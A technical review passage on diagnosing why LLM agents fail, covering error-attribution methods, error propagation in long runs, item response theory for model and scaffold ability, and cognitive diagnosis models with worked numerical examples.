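Labels are expensive, so two groups have tried to do without them. Yeh and colleagues turn each action in 100 successful runs into a vector from inside a language model, then train a small network on how these vectors change during a run. In a failed run, the network flags the actions that deviate most from this pattern. The method improved F1 over prompted models by 20% on the kind of tasks it had trained on and by 7% on others, and it ran at least 200 times faster.

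An unusual action may only be a symptom, however. After a wrong click, an agent may spend ten actions trying to get back, and those will look stranger than the click. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. Their method, SOAP, uses failed runs in which nobody has marked the error. It gives each action a base score S for how far it departs from the common patterns in those runs. It then passes part of the later scores back to the earlier actions on which they depend:

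new score of action i = Sᵢ + γ × (weighted average of the scores of later actions)

The weights measure how strongly a language model attends to action i when it processes each later action, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Take three actions with base scores 3, 1 and 4, so that the last looks worst. Suppose action 2 depends entirely on action 1, and action 3 depends 90% on action 1 and 10% on action 2. For action 1, the weighted average of the later scores is (1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4) / 1.9 = 2.42. With γ = 0.6, its new score is 3 + 0.6 × 2.42 = 4.45. Action 2 gets 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4 and action 3 keeps its 4, so action 1 now looks worst.

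With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP identified the right action in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones. Without the correction, it did so in 39.2% of the short runs. The method of Yeh and colleagues, which was built to flag a set of errors rather than a single one, scored 16.7% on the short runs and 10.1% on the long ones. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose SOAP's settings, so it isn't entirely label-free.

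### Planted errors and natural ones

The highest reported accuracy comes from a method that does train on labelled errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each action by the words and letter sequences in it, and trains a simple model to rank the faulty action above the others in the same run. The model identifies the faulty action in 90.9% of the failures in Who&When Pro. But these failures are artificial. Each was made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error, as *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes. On TraceElephant, a set of 218 natural failures, the method's accuracy is 27.1%.

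Length explains some of the difference, since the artificial runs average about 6 entries and the natural ones 27. An injected error may also differ in wording from the text around it, which would help a method that works on wording. The best figures in these studies for naming the exact action are:

| Test set | Kind of error | Best accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | Injected | 90.9% | RecordRoute |
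| Who&When, short runs | Natural | 52.4% | GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly |
| Who&When, long runs | Natural | 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly |
| TraceElephant, all runs | Natural | 27.1% | RecordRoute |
| TraceElephant, two of its three agent systems | Natural | 42.6% and 30.4% | SOAP |

Studies use different test splits, so small gaps between methods mean little. On natural failures in long runs, the best methods are still wrong more often than right.

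### Testing a diagnosis by replay

All these scores measure agreement with an annotator, who may be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a causal claim needs an experiment that restores the run to the point in question, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this with several replacements for an action, and counts the action as a cause of the failure if any replacement leads to success. An agent that sometimes succeeds on a second try could do so here by luck, even if the original action did not cause the failure.

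*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for luck with a placebo, much as Shao and colleagues did with their help messages. A model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and, as the placebo, five times from its own original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so four successes with the replacement and one with the original action give 80% − 20% = +60 points. On 62 failures in a simulated shop's back office, the highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged +51.3 points. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and there were five failures that no model could repair.

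Replacing a step and replaying the run gives stronger evidence than agreement with a label, but a good replacement shows where someone could still have saved the run, which may be well after the original error. Evaluators also need to restore the environment exactly for a replay, which many real environments don't allow.

### How errors spread through a run

Rahman and colleagues give the fullest account of what errors look like in long runs. They studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 at a command line ("computer use"), 565 in software engineering and 102 in bioinformatics. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the first two annotators scored 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

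The codebook for classifying the mistakes had 88 categories in 10 families and was written before the classification began. Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and command-line runs into 78 of those categories. Two models agreed moderately well on the family (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the exact category (0.30), so only the families are reliable enough to use.

Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45.1% of the mistakes, and planning errors another 24.0%. But the models classified only 35% of the faulty actions as fresh errors, and the rest as consequences of earlier ones. They classified 69% of reasoning errors as fresh, and 75% of errors about tools and the environment. Many of the bad commands follow from a false belief, so an analyst who only counted error types would overestimate how much agents need practice at issuing commands.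 Setup errors, such as assuming that a tool or version is present, clustered early in the runs.

Errors also came in clusters. In software engineering, the next action was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct action and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as errors spreading from one action to the next. Spreading surely explains some of the gap, but pooling easy and hard runs would also produce part of it, because the hard runs contribute most of the wrong actions and most of the actions that follow them.

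After a first mistake, the agent failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. Recovery depended heavily on the environment. In software engineering, agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests alerted them. Command-line agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues treat this contrast as provisional, but if it holds, recovery rates reflect the feedback an agent receives as well as its own ability.

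In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. This is a problem for attribution, because a method that must always name one action will name one in these runs too. Even where annotators did find a first mistake, the best of six frontier models located the exact action in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of command-line runs. Allowing an error of three actions either way raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on the software runs from 21.9% to 48.7%, so models often pick an action close to the right one. A small model (4 billion parameters) that Rahman and colleagues trained on their labels did better than the frontier models.

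### From an error to a missing skill

An error is an event in one run, even when it is located perfectly, and some errors are not evidence about the agent's skills. Four of the nine categories in AgentRx cover such errors: requests that lack necessary information, requests for which no tool exists, blocks by safety rules or access limits, and system faults. On τ-bench, missing information from the user accounted for a third of the critical failures.

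Several studies nevertheless try to connect errors to abilities. In *TRACE* (2026), Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues examined about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. They grouped failures into those in planning and acting, monitoring progress, and judging the outcome, then mapped each type of failure to skills such as tracking state, self-correction and following policy. Some patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families. Lasting weaknesses in the models could explain this, but so could an awkward feature shared by the benchmarks, so the mapping is best treated as a hypothesis about each agent.

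The seven categories that Wang and colleagues use in HORIZON, their benchmark of long tasks, are closer to causes than to skills. Four cover what goes wrong during the run (the environment, the instruction, the plan, and the build-up of earlier errors), and three cover limits of the agent itself (too little memory, forgotten constraints, and false assumptions). In more than 3,100 runs across four domains, planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer. Wang and colleagues checked the labels on 40 runs and found a kappa of 0.61 between the human annotators and 0.84 between humans and the model. The 0.61 is the better guide to how far to trust a label, because a model can hardly be more reliable than the people who define the right answer.

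In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) track skills directly instead of judging errors. They built ten websites that log what each click achieves, and they sort the results into five skills: searching, filtering, navigating, inspecting an item and committing to a final action. Then they check which of the skills in a shortest solution the agent used at least once. On a question-and-answer site, Anthropic's agent used navigation where needed 30 percentage points more often than OpenAI's, but inspection 6.7 points less often. They don't measure whether attempts at a skill succeed, because the log can identify a skill, such as searching, only once the agent has completed it. This makes the measure hard to interpret when a run ends early, because an agent that never found the right item, and so had no reason to commit, leaves the same record as one that doesn't know how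 to commit.

All these methods start from single errors, and Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, warn that one failure may reflect a real defect, chance or the environment. Repeated runs can show whether the error was a slip. But every repetition uses the same repository, the same error message and the same scaffold, so a consistent failure could still come from any of them. To separate these, the evaluator has to vary the task, as ProbeAgent does with its sibling tasks. Here are three invented agents that all fail at the same version conflict, with ten runs per cell:

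| Task | Agent D | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conflict | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A similar conflict in another repository | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Original conflict, with the full error message shown | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

An attribution method could give all three agents the same label for the original task. Agent D may well lack the skill to resolve version conflicts, and testing it on a few more repositories would make that conclusion safer. Agent E can resolve such conflicts, so something about the first repository is causing it to fail there. Agent F's scaffold cuts off the part of the message it needs, so training it on version conflicts would waste time.

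## Item response theory: one ability score or several

Agents D, E and F all failed at the same version conflict, and the evaluator could tell them apart only by comparing their results on several tasks. Item response theory (IRT) is the standard way to make such comparisons on a large scale. Its statistical models predict an agent's chance of success on a task, called an "item" in IRT, from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Fitting these models requires only the table of successes and failures, not a record of the run.

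*Some Latent Trait Models*, a chapter on the basic models for items scored 0 or 1, uses "ability" "for convenience" to mean whatever trait a test measures. An agent's ability score on coding tasks may therefore reflect its skill with package managers as much as its skill at programming.

### The one-parameter and two-parameter models

The simplest model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, has one number for each agent and one for each task:

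P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty and e is about 2.718. The chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, and is 50% when they are equal. An agent with an ability of 1.5 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0.5, because the gap is 1 and 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73. On a task of difficulty 2.5, the gap is −1 and the chance is 27%. The scale is measured in logits, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e.

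The Rasch model treats all tasks as equally good at separating strong agents from weak ones. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each task a discrimination, a:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Setting a to 1 for every task gives the Rasch model again, as *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018) explains in its analysis of a physics test. If ability exceeds difficulty by 1 logit, the chance of success is 88% when a = 2 and 62% when a = 0.5. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses this model alongside plain accuracy to compare 24 language models on logic proofs.

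A low discrimination parameter (*a*) can be a sign of a gate, a step that agents must pass before they can attempt the rest of the task. If installation stops strong and weak agents about equally often, success on the task depends little on ability, so *a* is low. An unreliable grader would have the same effect.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so a fitting program adjusts all of them to make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible. It skips the empty cells.

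This may look circular, since a low success rate could mean that the task is hard or that the agents are weak. Comparing tasks that the same agents attempted solves the problem. Take the agents that solved exactly one of two tasks, X and Y. In the Rasch model,

P(only X) / P(only Y) = e^(θ − b_X) / e^(θ − b_Y) = e^(b_Y − b_X)

If 30 agents solved only task X and 10 solved only task Y, then Y is about 1.1 logits harder than X (the natural logarithm of 30/10). The agents' abilities cancel out of this comparison. In the same way, we can estimate the difference in ability between two agents from the tasks that only one of them solved.

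The table determines only these differences. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction, so researchers usually set the average ability to zero. If no agent solved a task, raising its difficulty always improves the fit, so there is no finite best estimate. Researchers either leave such tasks out or add a prior, an assumption that pulls extreme values towards the middle. The same problem arises for an agent that gets stuck at installation on every task, because lowering its ability always improves the fit. Its ability score then depends heavily on the prior.

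Krsteski and Meyer (2026) point out in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* that errors can also pass between the ability and difficulty estimates. The fit depends only on the gap θ − b, so a poor estimate of an agent's ability skews the estimated difficulties of the tasks it attempted. To limit this, they estimate a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty instead of a single best value.

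IRT models also assume local independence, which means that among agents of the same ability, success on one task doesn't help predict success on another. The stages of a single task badly violate this assumption. Suppose that, at a certain ability, half of the agents manage the installation and 80% of those then get the statistics right, so that 40% pass the statistics stage overall. If an analyst enters the two stages as separate items, independence implies that 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the agents fail the installation but pass the statistics, which is impossible because the statistics stage requires the installation. The fitted model would also count a failed installation twice, because the resulting zero for statistics would lower the ability estimate again. Some IRT models are designed for tasks solved in steps. Separate tasks can also violate the assumption, for example if they share a repository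 with a broken dependency.

### Separate scores for the model and the scaffold

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give the language model and the scaffold separate ability scores and add them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_model + θ_scaffold − b))

They fitted this to public results from four coding benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2.61 and the scaffold Claude Code scored −0.71, for a total of 1.90. The average difficulty on GSO, a benchmark about making software faster, is 2.91, so the agent's predicted chance of solving a task of that difficulty is 27%. With the ForgeCode scaffold, which scored 0.77, the same language model's predicted chance would be 62%.

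The split predicts new combinations well. Ge and colleagues held out agents whose language model and scaffold both appeared elsewhere in the data, but not together. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect):

| Prediction for a new combination | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
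|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model score plus scaffold score | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary Rasch model that has already seen the results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

They also tried other ways to combine the two scores. One was to take the lower score, which treats an agent as only as good as its weaker part. On SWE-bench Verified this gave an AUC of 0.937, against 0.939 for adding the scores. Adding works, but a difference this small is hardly evidence that a good scaffold makes up for a weak language model.

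The scores for individual scaffolds are less certain than those for language models. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once in the data, and those paired with a strong language model tended to score high. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the language model scores correlated at 0.974 with abilities estimated from runs that all used the same scaffold. However, the two sets of scores were bound to be similar because there were only about three scaffolds per language model.

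The additive model also gives a scaffold a single score for all tasks. Agent F's scaffold cuts off long error messages, which makes the agent fail on a version conflict but may be harmless elsewhere. The model would slightly lower the scaffold's score on every task, and a developer would not learn what to fix.

### What a difficulty score contains

A task can be difficult for reasons unrelated to the skill it is supposed to test. Krsteski and Meyer fitted a Rasch model to 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, attempted by 497 agents. They warn that a difficulty score "may absorb" the task's feasibility, the grader's strictness, the agents' familiarity with the task, and noise. Ability scores can likewise reflect the quality of the scaffold and its tools.

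Agents succeeded on only 9% of their attempts at one SWE-bench Verified task, a repair to the web framework Django. Its fitted difficulty of 2.58 put it among the hardest tenth of that benchmark, but Krsteski and Meyer had predicted roughly average difficulty from its description. An OpenAI audit had flagged the task because its instructions left out necessary information. Krsteski and Meyer suggest using large gaps between predicted and fitted difficulty to find faulty tasks. However, they checked only two audited examples, and their predictions are weak. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.23 when it did not. A task may therefore be harder than predicted because the prediction was poor, not because the task is faulty.

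They also show that AUC can make poor difficulty estimates look good. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. In another result, Ge and colleagues predicted the difficulty of new tasks from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution. Their AUC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified should therefore be compared with the 0.718 they got by ignoring difficulty.

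The features that predict difficulty on coding benchmarks may not reveal the gates in other tasks. Ge and colleagues had a language model explore each task's environment and rate eight properties, including how complex the setup and the dependencies were. Neither of those ratings made it into their standard set of 15 features, which they chose for being useful across all four benchmarks. Coding benchmarks usually give the agent an environment that already runs, so the omission isn't surprising and is only weak evidence about tasks where the agent has to do the installation.

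In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) apply a Rasch analysis to eleven current agents, each of which attempted 250 tasks four times. In each task, the agent had to find and repair security flaws in a repository without being told what or where they were. The agents fell into three tiers, with predicted chances of success of 77%, 61% and 42% on the task of median difficulty. Even the strongest agent had a predicted chance below 50% on 66 tasks.

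These figures show how much room is left for improvement, but they don't explain the failures. An agent must find a flaw before it can repair it, so a well-hidden flaw with a simple repair and an obvious flaw with a tricky repair can end up with the same difficulty. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also count an attempt as a failure when the model provider refuses the request, for instance because of a safety filter. Counting refusals this way lowers the ability score, even though they reveal nothing about the agent's security skill.

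The same thing happens in the repository example. Here are two invented tasks, with success rates for agents of ability 0:

| Task | Pass the installation | Then get the statistics right | End-to-end success | Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard installation, easy statistics | 20% | 90% | 18% | 1.5 |
| Easy installation, hard statistics | 90% | 20% | 18% | 1.5 |

A single ability score also loses information about the agents. If all agents attempt the same tasks, their Rasch abilities depend only on how many times they succeed, not on which tasks. In CWE-bench, ranking agents by ability is therefore the same as ranking them by average success rate. Two agents that each solve half the tasks get the same score, even if one fails where installation is hard and the other fails where statistics is hard.

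The Rasch model also implies that the agent with the higher ability has the better chance on every task. The CWE-bench results don't seem to fit this. GPT-6 Astra came fourth overall but led outright in three of the ten classes of security weakness, as many as Claude Opus 5.5, which came first. GPT-6 Astra solved 17 tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 never solved, and never solved 33 that Claude Opus 5.5 did. Some of this is chance, since the top four agents were within three points of each other and each class has only 17 to 40 tasks. Still, an evaluator who wants to know where an agent is weak needs more than its overall score.

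Adding more numbers per task does not solve the problem. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks*, use a four-parameter model:

P(success) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The floor c is the chance of success by guessing. The ceiling d, which Zhou and colleagues call feasibility, is the highest chance of success that a very strong test-taker can have. If a download server is down for 40% of runs, a ceiling of 60% describes the effect well. But the ceiling is the same for every agent, so it can't represent an installation that some agents manage and others don't. The estimates also rest on little data per item, because Zhou and colleagues estimated four numbers for each of 41,871 items from the answers of only 12 language models.

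### Adding abilities or multiplying chances

To represent an agent that is good at statistics and bad at installation, a model needs at least two abilities per agent. It also needs a rule for combining them. The most common rule adds them up, with a weight for each:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))

Here d is the task's overall difficulty, not the ceiling of the four-parameter model. Psychometricians call this kind of model compensatory, because a high value of one ability makes up for a low value of the other. The alternative is to work out a separate chance of success for each ability and multiply them:

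P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ − b₁)) × 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₂ − b₂))

This model is conjunctive (usually called "noncompensatory" in IRT). *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) compares conjunctive and compensatory models on a problem that needs two skills. In the compensatory model, the chance of success is high when either skill is high, but in the conjunctive model it is high only when both are.

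The conjunctive rule is almost as old as the compensatory one. Sympson proposed a model of this type in 1978. In *Multicomponent latent trait models for ability tests* (1980), Whitely, who later published as Susan Embretson, developed one for items that people solve in several stages. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) combines the conjunctive rule with a model of change over time, for cases where one skill can't make up for another.

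The two rules can give very different answers. Suppose an agent's gate skill, installation, is 3 logits below what the task requires, and its domain skill, statistics, is 3 logits above. With equal weights, adding gives −3 + 3 = 0, or a 50% chance of success. Multiplying gives 0.047 × 0.953 = 0.045, or about 4.5%. The table shows all four combinations:

| Installation | Statistics | Adding | Multiplying |
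|---|---|---|---|
| 3 above | 3 above | 99.8% | 90.7% |
| 3 below | 3 above | 50% | 4.5% |
| 3 above | 3 below | 50% | 4.5% |
| 3 below | 3 below | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The conjunctive answer makes sense for a task with a gate. An agent that nearly always fails the installation nearly always fails the task, however much statistics it knows. Perfect statistical skill would raise its chance of success from 4.5% to only 4.7%, while providing a working installation would raise it to 95%. Multiplying also matches how checkpoint probabilities combine, provided that the statistics factor is the chance of success after a successful installation.

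Compensation makes more sense when an agent can reach the same result in several ways. It might find a bug by reading the code carefully or by running many quick experiments, and strength in one could well make up for weakness in the other. A long task can involve both rules, with compensation within a stage and multiplication between stages.

The conjunctive model needs a separate difficulty for each skill, whereas the compensatory model needs only one per task. According to an estimate in the physics-test analysis, this would double the number of parameters, which is a serious problem when only a few agents have attempted each task.

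### Two planning abilities in language models

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these statistical models on language models, using ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 planning questions in eight types. Some types concern a single action, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as whether a fact can ever become true.

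The comparison used 27 test-takers: nine language models, each tested under three conditions (answering directly, reasoning first, and working in an agent scaffold with files for notes). The table below shows prediction error on answers left out of the fitting, along with AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise a statistical model for each extra parameter. Lower is better for all three.

| Statistical model | Prediction error | Correct predictions | AIC | BIC |
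|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two abilities, added | 0.353 | 84.7% | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two abilities, multiplied | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| Four abilities, multiplied | 0.319 | 86.3% | 24,773 | 25,632 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that planning involves two abilities and that strength in one doesn't fully make up for weakness in the other. The conclusion about two abilities has reasonable support, because a model that multiplies two abilities predicted held-out answers better than a model with one, and adding more abilities helped little. However, the gain in correct predictions is small, and Huang and colleagues don't report its uncertainty. The support from BIC is fragile because the BIC penalty grows with the sample size, and the reported values imply a sample of 9, the number of language models. With a sample of 27, the number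 of test-takers, BIC would favour a single ability.

The evidence against compensation is weaker, because the compensatory model in this comparison gives both abilities the same weight on every task. The sum θ₁ + θ₂ is then a single number per test-taker, so this is the one-ability model with extra parameters, and it could hardly have predicted better. A fairer comparison would let the relative weights of the two abilities vary between tasks, as the usual compensatory formula does.

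Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning (working out what an action does) and structural enumeration (working out what is reachable). Larger language models scored much higher on operational reasoning, and reasoning before answering also raised those scores. Neither model size nor reasoning first helped nearly as much with structural enumeration. All the language models tested were open-weight and had at most 27 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may not have the same weakness.

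The names of the abilities are interpretations, which Huang and colleagues tested with an intervention. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a verified list of everything reachable in each problem, in effect doing the enumeration for it. On questions about whether a fact can ever become true, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list itself, accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly. When the researchers refitted the abilities, they found that the verified list had raised the model's score for structural enumeration, with no clear change in its score for operational reasoning.

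This is better evidence than statistical fit alone, because it changes one thing and checks whether the expected ability responds. But the list made little difference on the other two question types that supposedly depend on enumeration. Accuracy went from 53.8% to 52.3% on one and from 6.9% to 10.0% on the other. "Structural enumeration" may cover more than one skill, or those questions may also be hard for another reason.

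### Fitting the conjunctive model to tasks with gates

The conjunctive model suits tasks with gates, but it still can't show which skill an agent lacks from end-to-end results on one kind of task. In the example with 3-logit gaps, an agent has a 4.5% chance of success whether it lacks installation skill or statistical skill. The two factors are interchangeable in the formula, so a long run of failures fits either explanation equally well.

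The variant with the code already installed separates them, because the agent that lacks only installation skill has a 95% chance there, while the one that lacks statistical skill has 5%. Embretson and Yang's *A Multicomponent Latent Trait Model for Diagnosis* extends Whitely's model to tests in which different items require different components. Other diagnostic models replace the ability scores with a yes or no for each skill.

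The agents' skills also need to vary somewhat independently. If agents that are better at installation are always better at statistics by a similar amount, a single score will predict their results almost as well as two. And if every task in a benchmark starts with an equally hard installation, the fitting program may still produce two ability scores per agent, but the prior will largely determine how it attributes failures to the two abilities.

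## Diagnostic models that infer which skills are mastered

The conjunctive models in item response theory give each agent a graded ability for installation and another for statistics. A developer deciding what to train may want to know only which skills the agent has and which it lacks. Cognitive diagnosis models (CDMs) treat each skill as either mastered or not, and infer the agent's skill profile from its pattern of successes and failures.

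Results can fit a single-ability model well and still contain information about separate skills. Junker and Sijtsma (2000), in *Cognitive Assessment Models with Few Assumptions, and Connections with Nonparametric IRT*, reanalysed the answers of 417 schoolchildren. In one kind of task, each child saw how stick A compared in length with stick B, and B with C, and had to work out how A compared with C. Other tasks used more objects, or compared size or weight instead of length. The Rasch model, which gives each child a single ability score, fitted most of these results well. But that score can't show whether a child has trouble reasoning about weight or loses track when there is a third fact to remember. To study that, Junker and Sijtsma split the tasks into six skills, three for the kinds of comparison and three for levels of working memory.

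### The DINA model

The best-known CDM is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". An "and" gate is an electronic logic gate that outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, and is unrelated to gating prerequisites.

The model starts from a skill profile α, with a 1 for each skill the agent has and a 0 for each it lacks. Two skills allow four profiles, and K skills allow 2ᴷ. The task's row in the skill map, q, has a 1 for each skill the task requires. From these the model works out an indicator η (eta), which is 1 if the agent has every required skill and 0 otherwise:

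η = α₁^q₁ × α₂^q₂ × … × α_K^q_K

Any number to the power 0 counts as 1, so skills that the task doesn't require drop out of the product. The chance of success then depends only on η and two error rates, the slip s and the guess g:

P(success) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

The chance of success is 1 − s for an agent with all the required skills and g for any other. An agent that knows statistics but can't install software has η = 0¹ × 1¹ = 0 on the full repository task, so its chance of success is g. If the team has already installed the code, η = 0⁰ × 1¹ = 1 and the agent's chance is 1 − s.

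Under DINA, an agent that lacks one required skill does no better than an agent that lacks them all. Like the conjunctive IRT models, DINA therefore suits tasks where lacking any one required skill blocks progress. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) chose it in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* because hard mathematics problems often need several skills together.

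A related model, NIDA, sets error rates for each skill instead of each task. Its formula, given in *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (Fang, Liu and Ying, 2017), multiplies the chances of success for each required skill. If the chance is 0.9 for a skill the agent has and 0.05 for one it lacks, an agent without the setup skill completes the full task in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of runs if it knows statistics, and in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% if it doesn't. An evaluator would need on the order of a hundred runs to notice the difference.

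### Diagnosing the agent that got stuck

Suppose every task has a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.05, and the four profiles are equally likely at the start. The agent fails the full task, then fails a task that requires only the setup skill. Finally, the evaluator gives it a task that requires only statistics.

Bayes' rule turns these results into a probability for each profile. It multiplies the profile's starting probability by the chance of each observed result under that profile, then divides by the sum of these products over all profiles. Every profile has the same starting probability, so it cancels and the table leaves it out.

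| Profile | Fails the full task | Also fails setup-only task | Then fails statistics-only task | Or passes statistics-only task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 |
| Setup only | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | 0.095 × 0.95 = 0.0903 | 0.095 × 0.05 = 0.0048 |
| Statistics only | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 0.9025 × 0.1 = 0.0903 | 0.9025 × 0.9 = 0.8123 |
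| Neither skill | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 0.9025 × 0.95 = 0.8574 | 0.9025 × 0.05 = 0.0451 |
| Total | 2.95 | 1.91 | 1.0389 | 0.8711 |
| **Chance that setup is missing** | 1.9 / 2.95 = 64% | 1.805 / 1.91 = 94.5% | 91% | 98% |
| **Chance that statistics is missing** | 1.9 / 2.95 = 64% | 0.9975 / 1.91 = 52% | 91% | 6% |

After one failure on the full task, each skill has a 64% chance of being missing. If the agent then fails the setup-only task, the chance rises to 94.5% for setup but falls to 52% for statistics, close to the initial 50%. A missing setup skill is enough to explain the failure on the full task, so that failure is no longer much evidence about statistics.

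If the agent had passed the setup-only task instead, the chance that it lacks the statistics skill would have risen to 87%. Failing the full task is therefore good evidence of a missing domain skill only for agents that can complete the setup.

Like IRT, the calculation assumes local independence, but here this means that task results are independent among agents with the same skill profile. The evaluator must therefore run the setup-only task separately instead of reusing the installation failure from the original run.

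### When one skill is enough

For tasks that offer several routes to the same result, the DINO model ("or" instead of "and") covers the extreme case, in which any one of the listed skills is enough:

η = 1 − (1 − α₁)^q₁ × (1 − α₂)^q₂ × … × (1 − α_K)^q_K

The formula for P(success) stays the same. Fang and colleagues note that DINO is common in psychiatric assessment, where any one of several disorders may lead a patient to answer yes to a question.

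DINA and DINO draw different conclusions from the same result. With the slip, guess and starting probabilities from the repository example, one attempt at a task that lists two skills gives these chances that a particular one is missing:

| Model | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| DINA (needs both) | 64% | 10% |
| DINO (needs either) | 84% | 35% |

Under DINA, a success is more informative about individual skills than a failure, because the agent probably needed both skills to succeed. The reverse is true under DINO. An analyst who applies DINA to a task for which either skill is enough will therefore credit successful agents with skills they may not have.

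The G-DINA model, from *The Generalized DINA Model Framework* (2011), avoids choosing between these rules in advance. For a task that lists two skills, it is

P(success) = β₀ + β₁α₁ + β₂α₂ + β₁₂α₁α₂

Here β₀ is the chance of success with neither skill, β₁ and β₂ are the gains from having each skill alone, and β₁₂ is the extra gain or loss from having both. Particular values turn it into the simpler models, as *Spectral Clustering Algorithm for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* sets out. With the error rates from the example, they are:

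| Rule | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ | β₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINA | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| DINO | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| Additive, with equal gains | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |

In principle, the data can show which rule a task follows. If the fitted β₁ and β₂ for the repository task are near zero, neither skill helps without the other.

G-DINA's flexibility takes a lot of data. According to *Comparison among cognitive diagnostic models for the TIMSS 2007*, which applied these models to a mathematics test, G-DINA has 2ᴷ parameters for a task that requires K skills, or 32 for a task that requires five, whereas DINA and DINO have two. The estimates can also make little sense. On one question in an English grammar test, G-DINA estimated a 70% chance of a correct answer for people with neither required skill and 46% for people with only the first.

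### Skills that are partly mastered

That grammar test comes from Shang, Erosheva and Xu (2021), in *Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnosis Models*, who object to treating skills as all or nothing. People master many skills gradually, and an agent may likewise resolve some version conflicts but not others. If a model only allows a skill to be mastered or not mastered, every inconsistent result has to be treated as a slip or a guess.

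Shang and colleagues give each test-taker a mastery score between 0 and 1 for each skill. Anew for each task, the model randomly marks each skill as mastered or not, using the score as the probability of mastery, and then applies DINA or G-DINA to the resulting profile. Ordinary DINA is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1.

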